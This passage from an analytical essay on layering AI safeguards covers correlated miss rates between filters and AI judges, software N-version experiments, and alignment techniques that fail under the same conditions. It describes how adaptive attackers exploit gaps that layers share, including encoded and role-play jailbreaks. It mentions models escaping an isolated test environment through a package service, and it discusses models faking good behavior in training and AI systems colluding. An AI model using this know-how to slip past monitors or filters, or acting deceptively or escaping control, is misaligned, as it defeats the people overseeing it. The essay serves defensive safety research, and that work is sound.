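Bunn found no public data to say which curve is right, and pointed out that adding guards can also make each guard more effective. Some guards at US plants said they would probably run from a terrorist attack because they were hopelessly outgunned, and a larger force might stand and fight. Bunn read Sagan's paper as a warning to think carefully, not as proof that adding guards would be a mistake. At a panel recorded by CISAC (2017), a Stanford research center, Sagan called the exchange with Bunn "more theoretical" and said it had made both of them see how little good empirical work existed on insider threats.

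Sagan's last problem is overcompensation, in which people who feel protected take more risk. The main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in January 1986 after two rubber seals in a booster rocket failed in the cold. Engineers had warned about the primary seal the night before. Four senior managers at Thiokol, the company that made the booster, at first supported a delay. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the second seal, which the cold had also stiffened. Others attribute the decision to pressure to launch on time or to a culture that had come to accept breaches of the design, but the managers did mention the second seal in their testimony.

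An AI developer would overcompensate if it released a more dangerous model because it had many layers of safeguards. This can be reasonable, since safeguards exist partly so that people can use a capable model, just as good brakes let a driver go faster. It is a mistake when the developer takes on more risk than the safeguards offset, which could easily happen if it multiplies the layers' miss rates without checking that the layers fail independently.

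Ghaffarzadegan used a simulation in *How a System Backfires* to test how the three problems combine. Adding guards eventually made security worse because of infiltrators, and shirking added to the damage. Overcompensation alone did not make additional guards harmful, but it left the system more exposed to infiltrators. The model was built on Sagan's hypotheses, so it shows what would follow if they were true. It also kept the organization's capacity to supervise guards constant as their number rose. The equivalent in an AI company would be adding layers without hiring anyone to oversee them.

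### Weak layers against a capable attacker

OscarD's essay gives several reasons in favor of layers, but also an argument against them that doesn't depend on complexity. A capable enough attacker may get past any number of weak layers with very little extra effort. OscarD's example is a government hacking unit that knows software flaws nobody else has discovered. No number of consumer-grade firewalls, antivirus programs and access controls would keep it out, so one highly secure layer would be better.

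This argument conflicts with the multiplication argument because the two rest on different assumptions about why attacks succeed. Multiplication assumes that chance decides the outcome separately at each layer, so an attacker who gets past one may be stopped by the next. If success depends on skill instead, an attacker who can get past one layer can also get past others of the same type. Suppose that 2% of attackers are experts and that each layer stops everyone except experts. Ten such layers would let through 2% of attackers, the same as one. A single stronger layer that also stops nine out of ten experts would let through only 0.2%.

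Extra layers may still slow an attacker, but not necessarily by much. Saltzer and Schroeder calculated that there are 456,976 possible four-letter passwords. If a system asks for two of them and confirms each one separately, an attacker needs at most 913,952 guesses, only twice as many as for one password. If the system reveals only whether both are right, the attacker may need about 209 billion. Layers behave like the separately confirmed passwords when the attacker can tell which one blocked a request, because the attacker can then defeat them one at a time.

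How far this undermines layering depends on who is attacking. Bunn notes that a guard force highly effective against three attackers may be hopeless against ten, and that nuclear regulators therefore specify the attack a site must be able to defeat. Most people who try to misuse a chatbot are not government hackers, and several mediocre filters may stop nearly all of them. OscarD is mainly concerned with a powerful state and a superhuman AI, and accepts that even weak layers are useful against them if the layers' weaknesses are unrelated. Lecture notes from the University of Minnesota recommend defense in depth but also state that "many weak security mechanisms don't add up".

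### Whether a simple, strong safeguard exists

The advice to build one strong layer is useful only if somebody knows how to build it, which is the case for some dangers. An agent with no internet connection cannot send stolen files over the internet, even if it has been jailbroken, and an engineer can check for a connection more easily than for a flaw in a classifier. Denying a model a tool it doesn't need is similarly simple.

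Such barriers tend to become more complex when people want to get work done behind them, because each exception made for convenience is one more thing to inspect. OpenAI's isolated test environment in July 2026 included a service for fetching software packages, and the models got out through it. A complete cut would have been simpler and safer, but the service was useful for the work being done there.

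A developer can put up a barrier of this kind against harmful answers only by refusing the whole subject. Handling a dual-use question, such as the one about a respiratory virus, takes judgment about context. A list of forbidden words is short enough for anyone to read through, but it misses paraphrases and may block a student's innocent question. The safeguards that judge context best are large models, so the developer here has to choose between a simple safeguard that is weak and a complex one that is stronger.

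Cost also pushes developers toward complexity. Schneier (2022), in *Security and Cheap Complexity*, relays a 2018 observation by a researcher at Google's Project Zero that simpler devices were cheaper to build for most of history, but computing has reversed this because complicated general-purpose chips are mass-produced cheaply. Making a complicated device imitate a simple one often costs less than building the simple one. Language models may have the same effect on safeguards, since a developer can instruct an existing model to act as a filter instead of designing a small filter for the purpose.

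Even a strong, simple layer can have a flaw that its designers missed. OscarD would rather have one clear argument that a superintelligent AI is safe than many vaguer ones, because people could check every step, but concedes that such arguments are hard to find and may contain an unnoticed error. The possibility of such an error makes a second layer attractive as a hedge.

Saltzer and Schroeder thought a simple design could still have a second layer. Another of their eight principles, separation of privilege, is that a lock should need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception is enough to open it. Bank deposit boxes work this way. The two principles are compatible as long as the designer keeps the parts separate and simple enough to inspect. Saltzer and Schroeder also wrote that their principles "do not represent absolute rules" and work best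 as warnings. If a design breaks one, the designer should review it until the possible trouble is either dealt with or shown to be unimportant. A developer following that advice would work out how a new layer could affect the existing ones before adding it.

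## The case for judging each layer by what it adds

Dependability researchers, who study how far people can rely on a system, start with how often its safeguards fail together, whereas advocates of depth and advocates of simplicity argue about how many safeguards it should have. Littlewood and Strigini applied this approach to computer security in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (2004). In their view, the number of layers matters less than how differently the layers fail, so judging whether another layer is worthwhile requires estimating what it would catch that the others miss.

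Their example is the internet's root name servers, which sit at the top of the system that matches names to addresses. There were 13, and any one could keep the service going. This is excellent protection against fires and floods, because a fire at one site does not spread to the next. An attacker who has to guess a separate password for each server faces about 13 times the work. But an attacker who finds a flaw in software that all 13 run needs hardly any extra effort, and if corrupting one server is enough to corrupt the whole set, each additional server gives attackers another way in. The 12 backups can therefore help a great deal, add almost nothing or do harm, depending on the threat.

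### The joint miss rate of two layers

Suppose two layers judge the same harmful requests. For each request, let M₁ be 1 if the first layer misses it and 0 if the first layer catches it, and define M₂ in the same way for the second. The averages of M₁ and M₂ are the two miss rates, p₁ and p₂. The product M₁M₂ is 1 only when both layers miss, so its average is the joint miss rate. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which here means:

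covariance = joint miss rate − p₁p₂

The correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of M₁ and M₂. It is 0 when the misses are unrelated and 1 when the layers always miss together. A quantity that equals 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Substituting this and rearranging gives the formula:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

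The first term is the product of the two miss rates, and the second corrects it for overlap. If each layer has a 10% miss rate, the first term is 1% and the square root is 9%, so the joint miss rate is 1% plus ρ times 9%.

| Correlation (ρ) | Both layers miss | Share of the first layer's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

A correlation of 0.4 makes the joint miss rate almost five times what multiplying the layers' miss rates would give, but the second layer would still catch more than half of what the first lets through. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) apply this formula to AI safeguards in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and point out that correlation shrinks the gain from a second layer but doesn't eliminate it, as long as that layer blocks anything the first admits.

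The correlation ρ can mislead when the layers differ in quality. If one layer misses 2% and the other 10%, ρ cannot rise above about 0.43, and at that value the weaker layer adds nothing because it misses everything that the stronger one misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, the same correlation would still leave a substantial gain from using both. The joint miss rate is easier to interpret.

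The formula also requires both layers to check the same input, so it does not apply when one layer rewrites a request before passing it to the next. In that case, only testing the layers together can give the joint miss rate.

### Why separately built layers miss the same cases

Software engineers once hoped that programs would fail independently if separate teams wrote them. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in 1986 with 27 versions of one program, running each on a million test cases. According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini's review, *Modelling software design diversity* (2001), the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Yet when Knight and Leveson grouped the versions in threes and took the majority answer, the groups were on average about ten times as reliable as single versions. Some groups still did worse than some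 single versions, so the average was not enough to show that any particular group was reliable.

Programs written by AI models show a similar pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports that Nogueira and colleagues found that programs from different models failed on the same tests. A majority vote among five programs improved results by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

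In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee proposed that programs written by teams with no contact can still fail together because some inputs are hard for everyone. They defined an input's difficulty as the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. In their model, two programs fail independently on any given input, but their failures are correlated across inputs. When one program fails, the input is probably hard, so the other program is more likely to fail too.

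The same reasoning applies to AI safeguards. Suppose two layers screen 1,000 harmful requests. Both catch all 800 easy ones, and each has an independent 50% chance of catching each of the 200 hard ones. On average, each layer misses 100 requests, or 10%, and both miss the same 50, or 5%. That is five times the 1% we would get by multiplying their overall miss rates. The correlation between their misses is about 0.44, although neither layer influences the other.

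The Eckhardt and Lee model gives a joint miss rate equal to the square of the average miss rate plus the variance of the difficulty (how much it differs between requests). Here that is 1% plus 4%. The variance is zero only if every request is equally hard, so in practice the model always predicts some overlap. Keeping the two teams apart cannot remove this overlap, because it comes from differences between the requests.

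In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to programs built by different methods, so that what is hard for one may be easy for another. Suppose the first layer misses only 200 requests written in cipher, and the second misses only 200 others hidden in long role-plays. Each would still miss 10%, but the joint miss rate would be zero because no request would get past both. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming such a favorable pattern in a real system. They concluded that engineers have to measure the dependence between failures and cannot just assume the failures are independent.

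A developer can still try to reduce the overlap. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish separation, independence and forced diversity. Separation means isolating the layers and the people who build them from common influences. OpenAI does some of this when it trains a model's refusals separately from its classifiers. Separation can at best achieve independence, and it usually falls short because some cases are hard for both layers. Forced diversity means requiring the layers to use different methods, in the hope that they will find different cases hard. For example, one layer might read the text while another reads the model's activations.

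Tailored diversity requires knowing where the existing layers are weak. A developer might collect the attacks that get past a filter and build the next layer to catch them. Programmers can rarely do this for ordinary software because they don't know what bugs they will write. The approach suits security better because engineers can sort attacks into types and often know which clues a detector relies on.

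### Choosing a layer that covers the others' gaps

For a developer choosing two filters, picking the two that score best in tests can be a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini show why, using intrusion detectors, which are programs that watch a network for break-ins. The same problem arises in an invented example with AI filters, where half of the attacks use role-play and half use encoded text, and the two filters in a pair miss attacks independently within each type.

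| Filters | Role-play attacks missed | Encoded attacks missed | All attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| B | 4% | 20% | 12% |
| C | 38% | 2% | 20% |
| A and B | 0.08% | 3.6% | 1.84% |
| A and C | 0.76% | 0.36% | 0.56% |

C is the worst of the three filters on its own, but it works better with A than B does because it catches the encoded attacks that A tends to miss. Someone who only multiplied the overall miss rates would choose A and B, expecting a joint miss rate of 1.2%, compared with 2% for A and C.

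The figures for the pairs assume that the filters miss attacks independently within each type, which may be wrong. Littlewood and Strigini therefore give an upper limit that holds without this assumption. Two filters cannot both miss a type of attack more often than the better of the two misses it alone, so A and C together can let through at most 2% of either type. A and B might let through as much as 18% of encoded attacks and 10% of attacks overall, which is no better than A alone. A developer could conclude that C is worth having without estimating any correlation, but would need miss rates for each type of attack. Littlewood and Strigini complained that tests of intrusion detectors often reported only averages.

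An added method also has to be reliable enough. Littlewood and colleagues warn that a very different method may be so much less reliable that pairing it with the best method works worse than using the best method twice. But two mediocre methods with different weaknesses can work better together than the two best methods.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested how well a layer's score on its own predicts what it adds to other layers. The test used 560 agent actions that a safeguard should block, one layer of 174 text-matching rules, and four language models acting as judges. Adding a pack of rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human as misses. But the extra rules caught nothing new when combined with any three of the judges, which had already caught those cases. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 85.7%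 of the actions by itself but caught two or three that each group of three judges missed.

A layer needs more than unrelated errors to be useful. On one set of cases outside its specialty, Yang's rule layer missed 52.9% of the actions it should have blocked. Yang notes that such a layer lets through about half of what the other layer misses, even when their errors are independent.

### When another layer is worth adding

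These ideas imply that a layer is worth adding only if the harm it prevents exceeds the combined harm from added false refusals and new failures, plus the running costs. Each term covers only the change the layer makes to the existing stack, so a request that another layer would have blocked anyway, whether harmful or harmless, counts neither for nor against the new layer.

Suppose a system receives a million requests, of which 100 are harmful, and its one layer misses 10 of those. A proposed second layer also has a miss rate of 10%. On average, it would catch 9 of the remaining 10 if the two layers' misses are uncorrelated (ρ = 0), or 5.4 if ρ = 0.4. It would also refuse about 5,000 harmless requests that the first layer allowed, or 0.5% of all harmless requests. If ρ = 0, that is roughly 560 false refusals for each additional harmful request stopped, and if ρ = 0.4, it is about 930.

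Whether this is a good trade depends on what each kind of error costs. If each false refusal wastes $2 of someone's time and running the layer costs $2,000, the total cost is $12,000. The layer is then worthwhile if the harmful requests it stops would have caused, on average, more than about $1,300 of damage each at ρ = 0, or $2,200 at ρ = 0.4. An insulting message would probably fall below these thresholds, while usable instructions for a biological weapon would be far above them.

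A third layer of the same quality would stop far fewer harmful requests. Even if all three layers missed independently, only one harmful request would reach it on average, and it would catch 0.9 of a request while refusing nearly 5,000 more harmless ones. The damage needed to justify it rises to about $13,000 per request stopped. The benefit falls with each layer while the cost stays roughly constant, so under this rule the developer eventually stops adding layers.

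False refusals accumulate because any one layer can cause them, whereas a harmful request gets through only if every layer misses it. If each of n layers wrongly refuses a share f of harmless requests, independently of the others, a harmless request passes all of them with probability (1−f)ⁿ, so the stack refuses a share 1−(1−f)ⁿ of harmless requests. Five layers that each refuse 1% would refuse 4.9% in total, and seven that each refuse 5% would refuse about 30%.

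Overlap between layers helps limit refusals of harmless requests. If all the layers refuse the same harmless requests, the total stays at f, and if they never refuse the same one, it rises to n times f. Alotaibi and Ahmed call a diverse layer "the expensive kind" because it refuses harmless requests that the others would have let through, although the whole stack they tested refused slightly more than even the independence formula predicted. The ideal new layer would catch harmful requests that the existing layers miss without refusing harmless ones that they let through. A layer may do only one of these, so a developer has to test it on both kinds of request.

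The last term in the rule, new failures, is easy to overlook. In *The Price of Safety* (2026), researchers tested four defenses that protect an AI agent's stored memories from planted falsehoods. They changed only the defense between tests, so they could measure each one's drawbacks directly. When they first nested all four, the component that ranks memories by relevance lost access to the memory store and failed on every test question. They fixed the fault before taking their measurements, but noted that a silent failure could have passed for a valid result.

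A new layer can also remove an existing protection. Airbus used separately developed software versions in its A320, but Boeing decided against them for its 777. As Littlewood and colleagues explain, Boeing reasoned that keeping the versions separate would limit communication between its software and system engineers, and that this communication helps catch mistakes in the requirements. Boeing still used diversity in its hardware, and like Airbus it used different types of processor as backups for one another.

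A developer should also compare the layer with other uses of the same money. In one early experiment that Littlewood and colleagues describe, adding a second version of a program masked about 70% of the failures that the main version would have had. If the second version doubled the cost, that benefit should be compared with what the same money would have achieved if spent on improving the first version.

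### Rare disasters and adaptive attackers

Critics can object that the quantities in this rule are hardest to estimate when the stakes are highest. Confirming a very low miss rate takes a great deal of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculated that a system must handle about 4,600 test cases without a failure before anyone can be 99% confident that it fails no more than once in 1,000 cases. For once in 10,000, it must handle about 46,000. The test cases must also resemble the real ones. It is also hard to estimate how often a dangerous answer leads to a catastrophe, because nobody has a long record of AI-assisted catastrophes.

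Adaptive attackers also complicate the joint miss rate, because it is an average over a mix of attacks and they choose the mix. Someone who learns that filters A and B are both weak on encoded text will send only encoded text, which raises the pair's miss rate from 1.84% to 3.6%. Alotaibi and Ahmed think the analogy with dependability fails here, because the older models assume a fixed, possibly unknown, mix of cases, whereas an opponent can look for weaknesses the layers share and target them. They recommend always stating which attacker produced a given figure. Yang, whose tests included no adaptive attacker, warns against treating the results as evidence of protection against one.

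Littlewood and Strigini reply that engineers once objected to software reliability figures in a similar way, because bugs are systematic and not random. A bug causes a failure every time the right conditions occur, but nobody knows when they will next occur. Attackers also act deliberately, yet the defender does not know who will attack, when or how. Probabilities express that uncertainty. Littlewood and Strigini accept that the estimates may be reasonable for vandalism by large crowds and close to impossible for a single attack by a hostile government. But anyone who declares a system secure enough without giving numbers is still judging the same quantities, in a form that other people cannot check.

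They add that rough numbers are often enough for a decision. Suppose the second layer in the earlier example guards against a disaster that would cost $10 billion. The layer is worth its $12,000 if each request it stops would otherwise have more than about a 1.3 in 10 million chance of leading to the disaster at ρ = 0, or 2.2 in 10 million at ρ = 0.4. A developer who puts the chance near 1 in 100,000 should add the layer at either correlation, and one who puts it near 1 in a billion should not. Experts could easily disagree about that chance by a factor of a thousand, so measuring the correlation more precisely would do little to settle the decision unless it turned out to be close to 1.

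This reply is stronger for rare disasters than for adaptive attackers. Setting an upper limit for each attack type gives some protection if the mix of attacks changes. Filters A and C together miss at most 2% of role-play attacks and at most 2% of encoded ones, so they miss at most 2% of any mix of the two. The limit no longer holds if someone invents a third type of attack or refines a familiar one until it gets past both filters. To find out how likely that is, a developer has to have skilled testers attack the full stack, and the results apply only to attackers no more capable than those testers.

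## Do different layers miss the same things?

Few researchers have measured how often two AI safeguards miss the same harmful case. The results so far suggest that similar layers, such as two language models reading the same text, miss many of the same cases, and that layers built on very different principles may have fewer misses in common. The oldest evidence comes from N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority answer.

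### The 1986 experiment and the dispute over it

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They gave 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a simple anti-missile system. Each student's program had to read radar echoes, check 15 conditions and decide whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million more tests. They counted a program as failing a test if any of its 241 results differed from those of a carefully checked reference program.

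Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures had been independent. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

A shared teacher doesn't explain this, because every shared fault in the first analysis involved programs from both universities. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Others remembered that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 0 degrees but forgot the case of 180 degrees. This omission made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, because the rest of their code differed. The first program also failed on every test where the second did, so it would have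 been useless as a backup for the second against this fault.

Algirdas Avizienis, a UCLA professor who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually and tested too little, and that the program was too small to allow much diversity. They thought stricter development would have removed most of the faults. They also pointed to a UCLA experiment in which identical faults were rare.

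In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs had failed less often than those in any UCLA experiment with published failure rates. They also objected that the UCLA team had counted identical faults in the code, when what matters is whether programs fail together on an input. Programs with different faults can still fail on the same input, just as two filters can miss the same request for unrelated reasons. Of the five experiments the reply compares, only two tested for independence, and both rejected it.

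The other experiment to reject it was a NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities. Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, including both Knight and one of the critics, John Kelly, published it in 1991 as *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. Redundancy still helped. According to Knight and Leveson's reply, the average failure rate fell from 0.6% for single NASA programs to 0.02% for groups of three. Years later, Cai, Michael Lyu (another of the critics) and Vouk still called fault correlation "a debatable topic" in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*.

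In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in place of students. They combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the 200 entry tests. On a million further tests, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Even when two programs came from different tools and both failed at least once, they failed on exactly the same tests in 87 of 158 pairs. The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, as the specification requires. Many programs measured the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle is enough when the points form a long, flat triangle.

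On average, each of these programs failed 387 tests, while a majority vote among three of them failed 131. But one program caused more than half of all the failures, and without it the single programs would have averaged about 173, so voting helped largely by overruling that program. The worst groups of three still failed 419 tests, and at least two members failed together on each one.

Safeguards usually don't use voting, since any one layer can block a request. Developers also can't use the software experiments to determine how much two particular safeguards overlap.

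### Rules and AI judges

Yang measured this overlap for safeguards that check an AI agent's actions before they run. The study's 1,119 actions were the 560 harmful ones described earlier, 379 that a safeguard should allow and 180 that call for a warning. Alongside the text-matching rules, the study tested four judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The judges saw each proposed action but not its human-written description, which often gave the answer away.

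The table compares two pairs of layers on the 560 actions that a safeguard should block. An action counts as caught if a layer blocked it or sent it to a human.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, as measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% (7 actions) |
| Haiku and Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% (29 actions) |

Opus missed 59 harmful actions. The rules caught 52 of them (88%), about the same share as they caught overall. Haiku caught only 30 (51%), although it caught almost 90% of all the harmful actions. Adding the rules to Opus would therefore catch 22 more harmful actions than adding Haiku, even though Haiku alone was slightly better than the rules.

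Yang expresses such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of fully independent layers, each with the same typical miss rate, that would let through the share of harmful actions that the real stack lets through. Let P be the measured joint miss rate, and let g be the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Then:

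multiplication-equivalent layers = ln P / ln g

A pair scores 2 if the two layers' misses are independent, and more than 2 if they overlap less than independent misses would. Haiku and Opus score 1.32 (P = 0.052, g = 0.105), while the rules and Opus score 2.06 (P = 0.0125, g = 0.119).

A pair can score well above 1 even when one of its layers is useless. Suppose one layer misses 50% of attacks, including all of the 5% that a second layer misses. The first layer adds nothing, but the pair still scores 1.62. Yang therefore reports a floor beside each score, which is what the pair would score if one layer added nothing. Scores also depend on whether sending an action to a human counts as a catch, so Yang calculated them both ways.

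| Pairs | If sending to a human is a catch | If it is a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Rules with one judge (4 pairs) | 1.80 to 2.13 | 1.86 to 2.09 |
| Two judges (6 pairs) | 1.21 to 1.57 | 1.22 to 1.44 |

On the second count, where no pair's floor was above 1.17, all four judges together were worth only 1.65 layers. A plausible reason for the difference is that rules and judges make different kinds of mistakes. A rule fires on a dangerous command even when the surrounding text looks harmless, while a language model can recognize a danger that no rule covers.

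The miss rates changed when Yang repeated the test with fixed model versions. An older Sonnet missed 21 of the harmful actions, whereas the newer one had missed 95 in the original test. But every pairing of rules with a judge still scored higher than every pair of judges.

### Why the rules may look better than they are

The rules missed 52.9% of the 87 harmful actions outside their specialty, in areas such as cloud identity, but only about 6% of the other harmful actions. On the unfamiliar cases, pairing the rules with a judge did better than pairing two judges in at most one of 12 comparisons.

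The low miss rates elsewhere probably make the rules look better than they are, because the rules and all three collections of test cases came from Yang's own project. The developers had tuned the rules on one collection and added new rules after finding gaps with another. Yang also tested the layers on 558 risky code snippets from a different team. Every layer missed most of them, and when the rules were paired with a judge, their misses were only about halfway between complete overlap and independence.

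Yang did not find that the rules and the judges tend to miss the same things, but could not rule it out. Before collecting new verdicts from the judges, Yang decided that two layers would count as independent if a miss by one at most doubled or halved the odds of a miss by the other. None of the four pairs containing the rules met this standard, mostly because the layers shared too few misses to settle the question. The rules and Opus shared seven, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 2.6% for their joint miss rate, so the true rate could be nearly twice the 1.4% that independence predicts. All four pairs passed a looser test, but Yang rejected it because a pair of judges whose misses clearly overlapped also passed.

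Five of Yang's conclusions reversed depending on whether referrals to a human counted as catches or misses. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, far more than any other judge. It missed 1.4% of the actions and was the most accurate judge if those referrals count as catches, but it missed 9.8% and was unremarkable if they count as misses. Adding it to the other three judges seemed to catch 21 more actions, but eight of these were referrals. In all five reversals, counting referrals as catches made GPT-5.5 look better. The right choice depends on whether a person reviews the action before it runs and judges it correctly, which the study didn't test.

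### Models from different companies

Using judges from different companies did little to reduce the overlap when Yang tested a judge from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With referrals counted as misses, pairs that included the DeepSeek judge were worth 1.26 to 1.34 layers, compared with 1.22 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic models.

Larger studies of language models also find shared mistakes across companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen randomly among the three wrong answers. In a second collection of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even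 from different companies.

These percentages don't translate directly into joint miss rates, because Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and measured how often the wrong answers matched. A safeguard can wrongly allow a request in only one way, so what matters is how often two safeguards miss the same request. Even unrelated models would agree more than a third of the time, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

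*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared models' mistakes using a measure that corrects for accuracy, since two very accurate models often agree simply because both are usually right. It too found that models' mistakes grew more similar as the models became more capable. The researchers then had nine models grade the answers of 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A large Qwen model, for example, marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had done better on a multiple-choice version of the questions. If the same bias affects safety checks, an output filter may be too lenient toward a model that resembles it. This needs its own test, because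 grading exam answers is a different task from spotting dangerous ones.

The most striking figure comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven model families judged how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes, where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation:

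effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

With nine judges, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. On the main dataset, the panel's majority answer was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. Independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%.

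A majority vote loses some of the benefit of a varied panel. The best judge was wrong on 282 of the 1,000 items, but all nine were wrong together on only 51. If each wrong answer were a missed attack and any judge could block, the panel would miss 5.1% of attacks, compared with 28.2% for the best judge alone. If the judges' errors were independent, however, all nine would be expected to fail together on less than one item. Giving all nine a veto would also block many more harmless requests. Kohli's models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current. The test also treated the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer, even when they disagreed widely, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable readings.

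These results fit the pattern inside one jailbreak-defense stack. Yang reports that Alotaibi and Ahmed's team found a positive correlation in all 15 pairs of layers it could measure there. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains why coming from different companies is weak evidence that models are independent. AI companies train on much of the same public text, sometimes build on the same base model, and test their models on similar questions. The paper suggests adding other kinds of tools, such as programs that use fixed rules to check code for specific faults. These don't share a language model's tendencies, but they catch only the faults their designers had in mind.

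It is unclear how much of the overlap comes from similar training and how much from cases that are hard for any judge. Kohli used disagreement among people as a sign of difficulty and found that it explained only 7% of the panel's shortfall on the main dataset. Dividing the items more finely raised this to 13% to 34%, depending on the dataset. Yang estimated difficulty from the misses of other layers and attributed 32% to 62% of the judges' excess shared misses to it, depending on which layers supplied the estimate and how the study counted referrals. The choice of remedy depends on the cause. A model with different training could reduce the overlap that comes from similar training, but if a request is ambiguous to any reader, the developer may need information that isn't in the text, such as the account's history.

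### Alignment techniques that depend on the same conditions

Developers can also layer techniques during training. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) examined under which of seven conditions each of seven techniques for making AI systems behave as people intend might fail. They reasoned from how the techniques work and did not measure any failures.

Four of the techniques show the pattern. Two train a model on ratings of its answers from people or another AI system. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters patterns inside the model that correspond to traits such as honesty. A "yes" in the table means the technique may fail under that condition.

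| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers won't accept the cost | No | No | Unclear | No |
| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models learn early in training to fake good behavior | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AI systems collude | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training on a narrow bad task spreads bad behavior | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
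| Judging work is not much easier than doing it | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Good behavior in training does not carry over | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first two columns differ only in the row for collusion, which isn't a problem for human ratings because no second AI system takes part. A third technique, which trains a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgments, has the same entries as AI ratings. Dung and Mai conclude that relying only on these three cheap techniques carries high risk. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since both may fail only under the last condition. But nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice or whether developers can combine the two.

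The remaining two techniques have the fewest "yes" entries but would require developers to give up much more. One is Scientist AI, a proposed system that would explain the world and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. It is the only one of the seven that would not depend on good behavior carrying over from training. Its developers would probably have to accept a less capable system, which gives companies a reason to choose something else. Dung and Mai therefore suggest public funding for such work. They also argue that researchers should often favor a technique that fails in different conditions from the rest over a more reliable one that fails in the same conditions.

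The table can't give a joint failure rate. A "yes" means only that the chance of failure is more than negligible. It doesn't show how likely the condition is or whether two techniques would fail on the same occasion. Some entries are also debatable. For iterated amplification, in which a person repeatedly breaks hard tasks into easier ones for AI systems, Dung and Mai rule out problems with deception and collusion in the table but say in their discussion that both may occur. They call the analysis exploratory and expect evidence to revise it. For now, the analysis is mainly useful for identifying assumptions that several layers share, so that they can be tested.

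### What these designs cannot show

None of the measurements above gives a joint miss rate against an attacker who is looking for actions that every layer misses. Attackers who adapt to the defenses have defeated layered pipelines. In Yang's test, the rules and Opus missed the same seven of 560 harmful actions, and an attacker who could produce more actions like those seven might get through every time. Yang notes that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches, which would leave the judge as the only working layer.

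The tests also can't reveal a gap in the policy that defines harm. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that every automatic check compares something with a stated requirement and can't tell whether the requirement is right. If a developer's policy leaves out a type of attack, every layer that follows the policy may allow it, and a test whose labels follow the same policy wouldn't count that as a miss.

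Three layers can share more misses than independence predicts, even when each pair does not. Suppose attacks come in four equally common types. Layer A misses types 1 and 2, B misses types 1 and 3, and C misses types 1 and 4. Each layer misses half of the attacks, and each pair shares a quarter, as independence predicts. But all three miss type 1, so the stack lets through a quarter of the attacks, twice the 12.5% that independence predicts. Yang tested all five layers together, but they shared only two misses, too few for a precise estimate.

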